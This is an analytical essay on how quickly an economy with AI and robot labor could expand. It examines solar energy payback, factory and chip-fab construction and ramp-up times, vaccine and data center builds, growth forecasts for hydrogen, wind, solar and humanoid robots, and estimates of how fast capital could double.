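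Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, using American data for 2017, that today's solar power, including the equipment that delivers it, has a payback time of about 1.6 years, so the number of solar plants could double no faster than once every 13 months. No other industry in the comparison has a payback time above about a month. With robots doing all the work, Binder's model economy could double in about seven months on today's mix of fuels, but would need about 17 months on solar power alone. Free energy would shorten the seven months only to between five and six, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

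China's record supports the objection that better technology would shorten the payback time. In 2015 a kilowatt of wafers took about 5.4 kilograms of polysilicon. IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2013* (2014) gives an average of 100 kWh to produce each kilogram. At that rate, a panel needed about five months to generate the energy used to make its polysilicon alone. By 2022 a kilowatt of wafers took about 2.3 kilograms. Even at 70 kWh per kilogram, which the best plants had already reached in 2013, a panel then needed only about six weeks.

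Binder takes the objection much further and designs a solar power system for rapid reproduction rather than long life. Its panels are thin plastic films that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. The panels need to last only one year, and they use perovskites, crystals that absorb sunlight in a layer half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night. With power lines 1,000 kilometers long, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Binder calculates that, including production delays and the energy to build the factories, the system could double in 16 days. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, doubling would take about a month.

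Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes this design as exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow if AI supplied abundant labor. The design is good evidence that today's payback time is not a physical limit, but much weaker evidence about when anyone could build such a system, because it assumes decades of engineering progress. The battery's catalyst, for example, would have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the size and construction time of the 36 kinds of plant involved. A comment posted with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes a similar criticism of the whole series, that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is.

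The first machine economy would probably have to start with the silicon panels that factories already make. For a while, it could burn coal and gas, as China's solar industry did, to grow faster than the energy from its own panels would allow.

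## How long factories take to build and ramp up

China's polysilicon shortage lasted until new plants opened. Every industry has a similar construction lag, the time between committing resources to a plant and its first output. The plant then goes through a ramp, the climb from first output to its full rate. During both periods, the plant ties up materials, money and workers while producing little, which slows any economy trying to reinvest its output.

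### The stages of a project

| Stage | What it involves | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Approval of the site, building, emissions and power connection | An outline design |
| Design | Drawings for the building and its production lines | A choice of product and site |
| Construction | Foundations, frame, roof, pipes and wiring | Permits, and drawings for the foundations |
| Equipment delivery | Manufacture and shipping of the machines | An order, which can precede construction |
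| Installation | Placing the machines and connecting them | A dry, powered building |
| Qualification | Test runs to show that machines and products meet their specifications | Installed machines and trained staff |
| Ramp | Fixing faults, adding shifts and raising output | Qualification and a steady supply of parts |

The early stages overlap the most. Builders can pour foundations while engineers are still designing the interior, and managers can order machines and train staff before the building has a roof. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces typical schedules from Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, or fabs.

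| Region | Permits and design | Month construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 months | 14 | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10–18 months | 10 | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 months | 7 | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6–13 months | 6 | 13 months | 19 months |

Taiwanese builders take 19 months, but the same work could take 26 if they waited for the last permit and drawing. They finish 19 months ahead of American builders because they start construction 8 months sooner and complete it 11 months faster.

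Other steps depend on physical processes that extra workers can't speed up. Ordinary concrete takes about a week to reach two-thirds of its design strength and four weeks to reach all of it. Builders can shorten the wait with fast-hardening mixes, or avoid much of it by using precast columns and panels. In a fab, dust from drilling would ruin the chips, so crews must finish the dusty work, seal and clean the rooms, and run filtered air through them before installing the most sensitive machines.

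### How long recent plants took

Times in the table run from groundbreaking for new plants. For converted plants, they run from the announcement that BioNTech was buying the Marburg site and from the start of xAI's work in Memphis.

| Plant | Start | First output | Months | Full output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars, Shanghai | January 2019 | October 2019 | 9 | By December 2020 | Under 24 |
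| Tesla grid batteries, Shanghai | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 | – | – |
| Tesla and Panasonic battery cells, Nevada | June 2014 | January 2017 | 31 | – | – |
| BioNTech vaccines, Marburg, Germany (converted) | September 2020 | February 2021 | 5 | Spring 2021 | About 8 |
| Moderna vaccines, Laval, Canada | November 2022 | September 2025 | 34 | – | – |
| TSMC chips, Tainan, Taiwan | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | About 28 | – | – |
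| Bosch chips, Dresden, Germany | June 2018 | July 2021 | 37 | – | – |
| TSMC chips, Arizona | April 2021 | Last quarter of 2024 | About 43 | – | – |
| xAI data center, Memphis (converted) | May 2024 | July 2024 | 2–3 | September 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI and Oracle data center, Abilene, Texas | June 2024 | July 2025 | 13 | – | – |

*A dash marks a plant without a comparable date for full output. TSMC's dates are for volume production, which follows smaller trial runs.*

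Companies often announce when a plant makes its first product but seldom say when it reaches its full production rate, so published build times tend to leave out the ramp-up.

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the usual example of fast construction, but the 168 days often given as its construction time are how long it took to connect the plant to the power grid. Monika (2019), in *Tesla’s Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, cites the state news agency Xinhua for a period of 168 workdays between Tesla's application for the connection and the first flow of electricity on October 17, 2019. The summary line of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) gives 168 working days "from permits to a finished plant", although the article itself ends the period when the electricity arrived. The 168 days may also have been calendar days, or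 about five and a half months. The grid company said the connection took six months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply*, while 168 working days would be nearly eight months with five-day weeks.

Tesla signed an agreement with the city of Shanghai in July 2018, got land for its factory in October and broke ground on January 7, 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). The factory was making trial cars by October 23, nine and a half months after groundbreaking and 15 months after the agreement. Officials helped by issuing the plant's first acceptance certificate in August, within three days of Tesla's application, as Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019) reports.

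How long the ramp took depends on what counts as full output. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) gives the plant's installed capacity as 150,000 cars a year. The plant had built just under 1,000 cars for sale by the end of 2019, but the same update reports that it had already demonstrated a rate of more than 3,000 a week, excluding battery packs. That is about 150,000 a year, though demonstrating a rate is easier than sustaining it. Tesla then raised the plant's capacity to 250,000 and added a third shift, according to its *Q3 2020 Update* (2020). Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2021) reports that, nearly two years after groundbreaking, the plant could sustain the higher rate.

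Tesla's battery plant across the road went up even faster. CarNewsChina's *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months* (2025) dates groundbreaking to May 23, 2024 and trial production to December 27. Official production began in February 2025, according to *Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory goes from groundbreaking to production in 9 months* (Chen, 2025). But Tesla had announced the plant in April 2023 and had been using the city's streamlined approval service since December 2023, according to *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024). The plant also buys its battery cells from two Chinese suppliers and assembles them into large storage units.

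Making battery cells is harder because a factory has to coat and dry thin sheets of metal in very dry air, then charge each finished cell and store it for days or weeks to find the faulty ones. Tesla's Nevada plant took 31 months to start mass-producing cells, even though the company doubled its construction crew in 2016 and had 1,000 people building seven days a week.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, use Tesla Shanghai as a reference point for robot factories. They put its timeline at eight months, a little less than Tesla's own dates imply. They estimate that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months, so conversion saves the most time where new construction is slow. The estimate of 6 to 9 months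 is reasonable for a final assembly plant that copies a proven design, but it covers only the time to first output. It would be too short for the plants that make a robot's chips and battery cells.

### Vaccine plants

The two vaccine plants in the table both make COVID-19 vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), but the Marburg plant took five months to start and the other took 34. BioNTech bought the Marburg plant from the drug company Novartis, with biotechnology equipment and 300 experienced employees, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020). CHEManager's *BioNTech Starts mRNA Production in Marburg* adds that the site had two bioreactors BioNTech could adapt. BioNTech (2021) announced the first mRNA production on February 10, and European regulators approved the plant's output in late March.

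The Marburg vaccine plant had run "at full speed since spring 2021", according to Healthcare Mittelhessen's *Vaccine production in Marburg using mRNA technology to combat the corona pandemic*. BioNTech (2021) put the plant's eventual capacity at up to a billion doses a year and reported that 200 of its 400 employees worked in round-the-clock shifts. A batch yielded about eight million doses, so to reach that capacity the plant would have had to finish a batch roughly every three days.

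Moderna broke ground at Laval on November 7, 2022 and completed construction by February 23, 2024 (Government of Canada, 2024). Health Canada licensed the plant in September 2024 (Pharmaceutical Technology), and the Government of Canada (2025) announced the first doses a year later. More than half of the 34 months from groundbreaking to first doses came after the building was complete. The emergency was over, and these vaccines sell mainly in the fall, so Moderna may have had little reason to start production sooner. The gap between the two plants exaggerates how much time conversion saves.

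Much of the work after construction is validation. A manufacturer has to make full-size batches at the new site, test them, and show regulators that the process gives the same product every time. Results from another factory are not enough, because small differences in equipment can change a biological product. A new vaccine plant typically takes three to four years to set up, according to *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience for SARS-CoV-2*. Clinical data for the Ebola vaccine were available in 2017 and 2018, but regulators could not approve it until its maker had established the commercial factory. Moderna's plant in Melbourne made test batches while approval was pending, according to mRNA Victoria's *Population scale mRNA manufacturing*.

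*Resilience in the Vaccine Supply Chain* found that materials were the worst problem when production surged. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* describes mRNA vaccine makers' difficulty in getting enough of the enzymes and other ingredients they need from certified suppliers. Sterile filters and the disposable plastic bags that line bioreactors also ran short. In early 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American controls were cutting off its supply of both. To switch to another brand of filter, a vaccine maker would have to show that the change did not affect the product.

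Trained staff are also hard to replace, because companies spend years adjusting each production step and much of what they learn never leaves the company. *Increasing efficiency in vaccine Production* calls this know-how probably the most critical barrier to developing second-generation vaccines quickly. The Marburg plant's 300 employees may have saved BioNTech more time than the buildings did.

*Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines* points out that filling vials can hold up a finished vaccine, especially when many vaccines compete for the same filling lines. Marburg avoided building its own lines by sending its product to partner sites.

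### Chip fabs

The best data on fabs come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), which covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia.

American fabs became slower to build, averaging 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Fabs begun in the 2010s took 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. VerWey blames American permitting rules for part of the gap, but the data only weakly support this because they start with construction and so miss most of the permitting. Some of the delay after construction starts may still be regulatory, since fabs need further permits for their chemicals and gases. Exyte also blames the lack of round-the-clock construction in the United States.

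The gap is wider in Exyte's schedules than in VerWey's averages, probably because the schedules end at a different point. Semiconductor Digest describes Exyte's American figure as the time until a fab can start producing wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. But Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes the Taiwanese figure as ending at handover, when the builder passes the fab to its owner. Handover fits better with VerWey's data, in which Taiwanese fabs took about eight months longer than Exyte's 13 months of construction.

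Exyte estimates that equipment makes up over 80 percent of a fab's cost. A large fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, each ship in 40 freight containers. Only ASML makes these machines, so a chipmaker can't get one sooner from another supplier.

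In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said too few workers had the skills to install equipment at its Arizona factory, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. TrendForce reports a delay of a year. It also lists delays at Intel's site in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas, but those are weaker evidence of a construction limit, because Samsung had been waiting for subsidies and Intel was short of money and customers when it later postponed Ohio to 2030 or beyond.

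Once a fab's tools are running, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A fab that raises its yield from 30 to 90 percent triples its useful output without new machines. Raising yield is slow because an advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and takes around three months to finish, so the full effect of changing an early step may not show in finished chips until the next quarter. Measurements along the way catch many faults sooner, and engineers can run many experiments at once, but each wafer still takes just as long to finish.

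### Average times to build

Most plants take longer than the famous cases. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, collected newspaper and trade journal reports on plants built by firms in a large database of company accounts. The average lead time was about two years in most industries, and it did not vary with the business cycle. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* gives similar figures for recent American projects. Manufacturing projects that finished in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 27.7 months if they were worth $100 million or more, and 18.4 months if they were worth $10 million to $99 million.

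The largest study, *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), tracked more than 100,000 projects in India, including factories, railways and irrigation canals. Completed projects took a median of 2.5 years from announcement to completion and a mean of about 3.5, and a tenth of them took ten years or longer. These figures leave out projects that were still unfinished when the data ended, many of which were presumably slow.

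Larger projects took longer, but not in proportion to their cost. A project that cost 1 percent more took 0.18 percent longer, so one that cost ten times as much would take about 50 percent longer. Koeva Brooks found that lead times generally did not depend on size, but her sample was much smaller. Either way, building one big plant usually adds capacity faster than building several small ones in succession, though building the small ones at the same time could be faster still.

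Fernandes and Rigato also tested whether firms can choose how fast to build. After audits that began in 2015, Indian banks had to set aside more money against bad loans, and some cut their lending. Firms that relied on the worst-affected banks finished projects already under way sooner and started fewer new ones, which suggests that building times are not purely technical. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to affected banks raised the chance of completing a project in a given period by 6 percent and cut new starts by 7.5 percent.

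Their explanation is that a firm short of credit needs cash soon, and finishing a nearly complete plant is the quickest way to get it. The result is good evidence that ordinary building times contain some slack. It does not show how much, because these firms were responding to a modest credit squeeze, not trying to build as fast as they could.

### What faster construction costs

The simplest way to build faster is to work more hours. Suppose a factory takes 100 weeks, made up of 80 weeks of work by a crew on a 40-hour week and 20 weeks of waiting for concrete, deliveries and tests. Crews working all 168 hours of the week could do the 80 weeks of work in 19, and the project would take 39 weeks. If night work and crowding made each hour a quarter less productive, it would take about 45 weeks. However fast the crews worked, the project would take at least 20 weeks unless faster-setting concrete,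 earlier orders or shorter tests reduced the waiting.

Researchers at ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for global food disasters, have estimated that building emergency food factories around the clock would take about a third of the normal time and cost roughly 1.5 times as much. These figures are close to those in the invented example, but they are also calculated, since nobody has built these factories. In a disaster, the equipment might arrive late.

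Crews worked around the clock to build the Pentagon during the Second World War, and Fernandes and Rigato quote a final cost of $63 million against a budget of $35 million. The 80 percent overrun is an upper estimate of how much building faster added to the cost, because the army also enlarged the building during construction.

Spending much more on construction can add relatively little to a factory's total cost when the machines inside cost much more than the building. Exyte finds that construction costs about twice as much in the West as in Asia, but that the whole fab costs only about 20 percent more. A chipmaker that doubled its construction budget to open sooner would raise its total cost by a similar share, but its expensive tools would sit idle for less time while the building was finished.

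An urgent project can also take workers and machinery from other projects. In early 2020, Wuhan built hospitals in weeks by bringing in crews and equipment from across China and working day and night. China did not have enough crews and equipment to build everything at that speed. Record times for single projects are therefore a poor guide to how fast a whole economy could build with the same workforce.

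### The AI data center boom

AI data centers are the largest current test of fast construction. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026 in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to about $740 billion, using the top of the range where a company gave one. That would be an 80 percent rise in a year, fast enough to double spending in about 14 months.

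Computing capacity need not grow at the same rate as spending. Much of the money buys chips, whose prices and performance change quickly, and some of it pays for buildings that will open later. Like the expansion of American aircraft production after 1940, the boom also draws on a much larger economy, which supplies its chips, power equipment and electricians.

The fastest well-known project converted an existing building. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and then doubled the number in another 92. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. The first buildings at Abilene, which were built on an empty site, took 13 months to start running AI workloads for OpenAI.

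A data center ramps up much faster than a fab because the slow learning has, in effect, already happened in the factories that made its chips. Its servers arrive already tested, and each row can start running as soon as it has power, cooling and a network connection.

Power has been the most common cause of delay. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked buildings with enough electricity to run them. Developers also face queues for transformers and turbines, shortages of electricians, and opposition from local residents. Weather has also caused delays. The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind stopped crews from pouring concrete for about two months at a site in Denton, Texas, that the computing company CoreWeave was waiting to use.

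Idle AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so companies building AI data centers have an unusually strong reason to hurry, and the money to do so. The Abilene data center still took over a year from groundbreaking to its first useful work, even though its builders bought the most complicated machines ready-made.

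## Forecasts built on past growth rates

Forecasters often use the growth rates of older industries to estimate how fast a new one could grow. They measure growth in a set of past cases, apply those rates to the new industry, and give a range to express their uncertainty. Energy researchers have developed this method furthest, because climate plans depend on how quickly new technologies can spread. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened, which helps in judging newer forecasts about robots.

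### Green hydrogen

An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen is called green if the electricity is renewable. In 2021 the world had about 0.6 GW of electrolysers, and climate plans called for 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) estimated how quickly the industry could reach that capacity.

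In their model, the capacity added each year is

b × C × (1 − C/M)

Here C is existing capacity, M is the most the market would buy, and b is the growth rate while C is still very small compared with M. Suppose b is 40 percent and M is 200 GW. An industry with 10 GW adds 3.8 GW in a year and grows by 38 percent. Once it has 150 GW, it adds 15 GW a year and grows by only 10 percent. Capacity follows an S-curve over time. Odenweller and colleagues also let M rise over time, to 254 GW worldwide in 2030 and 3,600 GW in 2050.

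They ran 10,000 simulations, drawing b and the capacity in 2023 at random from plausible ranges. For the main forecast, they took b from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, when both grew fastest. They then repeated the simulations with 11 cases of unusually rapid growth, including American aircraft and Liberty ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones.

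| | Growth like wind and solar | Growth like the emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of b | 39% worldwide, 50% in the EU | 126% |
| Chance that the EU reaches its target of 100 GW by 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Median year of fastest expansion worldwide | About 2045 | Before 2035 |

The forecast depends heavily on which past cases are chosen. The average simulation started with about 3.5 GW worldwide in 2023. Over seven years, growth at 39 percent a year would raise that to 35 GW, while growth at 126 percent would raise it to more than 1,000 GW if there were enough demand.

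The emergency average depends on a few wartime cases. Apart from American war production, nothing in the set grew by more than 100 percent a year. Odenweller and colleagues excluded Covid vaccinations because they grew far faster than everything else. Nearly all the series also measure accumulated stocks instead of yearly output. A shipyard that launches 100 ships a year has launched 100 after one year and 200 after two, so its total doubles while its output stays flat. Stocks are the right comparison for installed electrolysers, but the 126 percent does not show how fast factories can raise production.

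Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 hydrogen projects due to open in 2023. In 2021 developers had announced 4.3 GW of new capacity for that year, but they finished only 0.3 GW on time. Total working capacity was about 0.92 GW, below the lowest starting value allowed in even the cautious simulations.

Growth then sped up. According to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026), capacity doubled in 2025 to more than 4 GW. This was over four times the 2023 figure, so capacity had also roughly doubled in 2024. But capacity in 2025 had only just passed the average simulated level for 2023. To reach 254 GW by 2030, it would have to grow by about 129 percent a year for five years, slightly more than the emergency average.

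Few customers will pay for green hydrogen while hydrogen from fossil fuels costs less, so electrolyser factories have far more capacity than they use. By the end of 2025 they could make 58 GW of electrolysers a year but made less than 5 GW, according to IEA estimates in Argus Media's *Green H2 electrolyser sector enters consolidation* (2026). Green hydrogen's slow growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast industry can expand when customers want the product.

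The forecast was too high at first partly because both sets of cases include only successes. Odenweller and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities assume continued government support, so in effect they estimated how fast hydrogen would grow if it succeeded as wind and solar did. Carbon capture, whose projects have failed at similarly high rates, would have been a less optimistic precedent. Emergency build-ups would also look less reliable if the set included China's steel campaign of 1958.

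### Wind and solar power

Percentage growth is misleading for technologies that start small. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how much a technology adds each year as a share of a country's whole electricity supply. On this measure, a rise from 10 to 11 percent of supply counts ten times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

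Researchers fitted S-curves to data from the 60 largest electricity markets and measured each curve at its steepest point. Jewell, one of them, explains in Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that they chose this point because nobody knows at what level wind and solar power will stop growing.

| Yearly addition as a share of electricity supply | Onshore wind | Solar |
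|---|---|---|
| Average national peak | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1% | 0.4–0.9% |
| A leading large country | 1.5% (UK) | 1.1% (Japan) |
| A leading small country | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| World growth in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C | Above 1.3% | Above 1.4% |

The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* concluded that climate scenarios overestimate how fast wind and solar power can grow. Most countries with established wind or solar power seemed to have passed their peak growth rate, and countries that started later grew no faster.

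The historical maximum lasted about four years as a ceiling for large economies before solar power exceeded it. Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Electricity Review 2026* that world solar generation rose by 636 billion kWh in 2025. That increase was 2.0 percent of world electricity demand, which was 31.8 trillion kWh according to Argus Media, and it exceeded Chile's peak rate. China added 336 billion kWh, or about 3.2 percent of its own demand. Growth in a single year is not equivalent to the peak of a fitted curve, but even the world's three-year average, about 1.5 percent, exceeded Japan's peak.

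Fitting an S-curve too early can make a temporary slowdown look permanent. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that growth in many countries slows and then speeds up again, often after a change in policy. Their new model allows for such spurts. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries, and used machine learning to relate early national growth to later global growth.

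In a test, the model used data only up to 2015 to estimate shares of world electricity in 2023. Two simpler methods used the same data.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve (constant percentage growth) | 13% | 12% |
| Ordinary S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| New model, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The two simple curves, fitted to the same solar data, gave forecasts that differed eightfold. The new model came much closer to the actual outcome, but the researchers already knew that outcome when they built the model, and they kept the version that performed best. That is easier than predicting growth that has not happened yet.

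The model's median forecast is that solar power will supply 12.3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, which may already be too low. The share was about 8.7 percent in 2025, up 1.8 percentage points from the year before, and two more increases of that size would bring it to the forecast level in 2027. But Chinese solar installations fell sharply in early 2026, and the forecast could still prove right if that slump lasts.

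### Robots after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière apply a similar method to robots. They suppose robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand for them is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. Their precedents are six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. For each, they compare how much output multiplied per year before and after demand rose.

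| Case | Before | After | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
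| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

*The last two columns follow from the published multipliers.*

Denain and Rivière conclude from what they call the most comparable cases that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber lies far above that range because it started from almost nothing. Drones lie below it, which is a concern because they are the only robots in the table. But the drone figures look doubtful, because the same study reports that production of these drones began in small workshops and passed 2 million a year, which suggests growth much faster than the table's 32 percent a year. The figures may cover a broader class of drones.

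The next step is to convert the ratio into a doubling time. Output of wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuum cleaners, currently doubles every 42 months, so it grows by a factor of 1.22 each year.

- With a ratio of 1.4, it would multiply by 1.71 each year and double in 16 months.
- With a ratio of 2.2, it would multiply by 2.68 each year and double in 8 months.

The same calculation gives doubling times of 8 to 14 months for drones and 10 to 20 months for robotic arms. Denain and Rivière summarize the range for these mature types as 10 to 16 months, which is narrower than their inputs imply. If the ratio could be as low as that for drones or as high as that for rubber, the doubling time for wheeled robots could be from 5 to 22 months.

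It is also unclear why a shock should multiply whatever growth came before it. Suppose two factories both reach a limit of multiplying their output by 2.5 each year. If output had been growing by 10 percent a year at one and 100 percent at the other, the ratio of the annual growth factor after the shock to the one before would be 2.3 for the first and 1.25 for the second. American tank output was already multiplying by 2.57 a year before the shock, so a starting period with slower growth would have given a larger ratio. The growth that producers reached after each shock is more direct evidence, and it ranges from doubling every 5 months to doubling every 30 months.

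Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. They forecast that three years of growth at the accelerated rates would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

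They check this against the factories and parts that humanoids would need, and arrive at lower figures.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgment | Doubling time from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | 6–8 months |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well | Under 6 months |

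Building new factories would take much of the first year. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

The lowest of these forecasts requires no acceleration, because output that kept doubling every nine months would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030. The middle forecast is one-third to one-half of what the historical ratios give, and it deserves more trust because it is based on the parts that go into a humanoid.

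Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, though they expect these to speed up the expansion after the first waves of production. Their forecast therefore concerns how fast a human economy could make the first few million robots. Even then, assembly would not take many people. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

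The wartime cases can support a forecast of only about three years. American tank output fell in 1944 because the army needed fewer tanks, so nobody knows how long it could have kept growing. Robot production might grow for longer if demand lasted, but the war provides no example of such growth.

### A billion robots from car factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses wartime conversion more loosely. Carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years, so Todd asks what today's car factories could do if they switched to robots:

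1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms, or 135 billion kilograms in total.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of product would be 1.69 billion robots.
3. If half of that capacity survives the conversion, the factories could make 0.84 billion robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests it might take less than five years. The second step is the weak one, because it depends on a kilogram of robot being no harder to make than a kilogram of car. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel and glass, while a humanoid robot is full of motors, gears and sensors.

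An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 cars. At those rates, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 81 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Even this may be optimistic, because the robot rate is based on 60 percent of one company's target of 10,000 robots a year, and its plant currently makes 150 to 500.

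Parts are a bigger obstacle than factory space. A billion humanoids would need about 6 billion planetary reducers, one of the main types of reducer, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Making 6 billion in one year would require a 2,000-fold increase in output, and empty car factories would do little to help. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that materials and suppliers limit production far more often than the final factory does.

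Todd offers the estimate only as an order of magnitude, asks whether some component might be the bottleneck, and says the expansion could take much longer. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. Doing it in five years would require output to double about every three and a half months, faster than in any of the six wartime cases.

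*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, also draws on wartime conversion. In the scenario, superintelligent AI systems direct the switch from cars to robots faster than people managed conversion in the 1940s. The war is good evidence that carmakers can change products quickly when a government insists. But the extra speed depends on an assumption about AI that cannot be tested against the wartime record, as does Todd's guess that superintelligence could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster. Better planning would have prevented some wartime delays, such as those caused by steel being in the wrong shipyards. It would have done less about the shortage of machine tools, because the tools still had to be built.

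Whether a single product is a fair precedent depends on how many robots the forecast involves. Ten million humanoids would weigh about 0.8 million tons, less than 1 percent as much as the cars made in a year. Robot makers could buy the necessary steel, copper and electricity without straining suppliers, much as aircraft makers did at the start of the war. A billion humanoids would weigh 80 million tons, well over half as much as a year's cars, and many suppliers would have to grow too. Better precedents would then be whole industries that were already large, such as Chinese steel after 2000, where output took more than three years to double even in the fastest five years.

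## Calculations for an economy without human labor

Every historical growth rate comes from an economy that needed workers. Instead of extrapolating from those rates, some researchers ask how long today's factories, mines and power stations would take to reproduce themselves if machines supplied the labor.

### Capital that makes more capital

Forethought's estimate of about a year comes from a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They start with American manufacturers in 2022, which held $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all of that added value had gone into new plant, manufacturers would have built as much capital as they already had in 2.1 years.

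This simple division leaves out compounding and wear. New plant can start producing before the whole stock has doubled, which would shorten the doubling time to 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar use judgment to adjust their estimated doubling time of two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. Labor now accounts for very roughly half the cost of making capital goods, and the robots that replace it would also cost money. Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than offset that cost. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, since the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. This last adjustment has the largest effect and the least evidence. Without it,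 the estimate would stay near two years.

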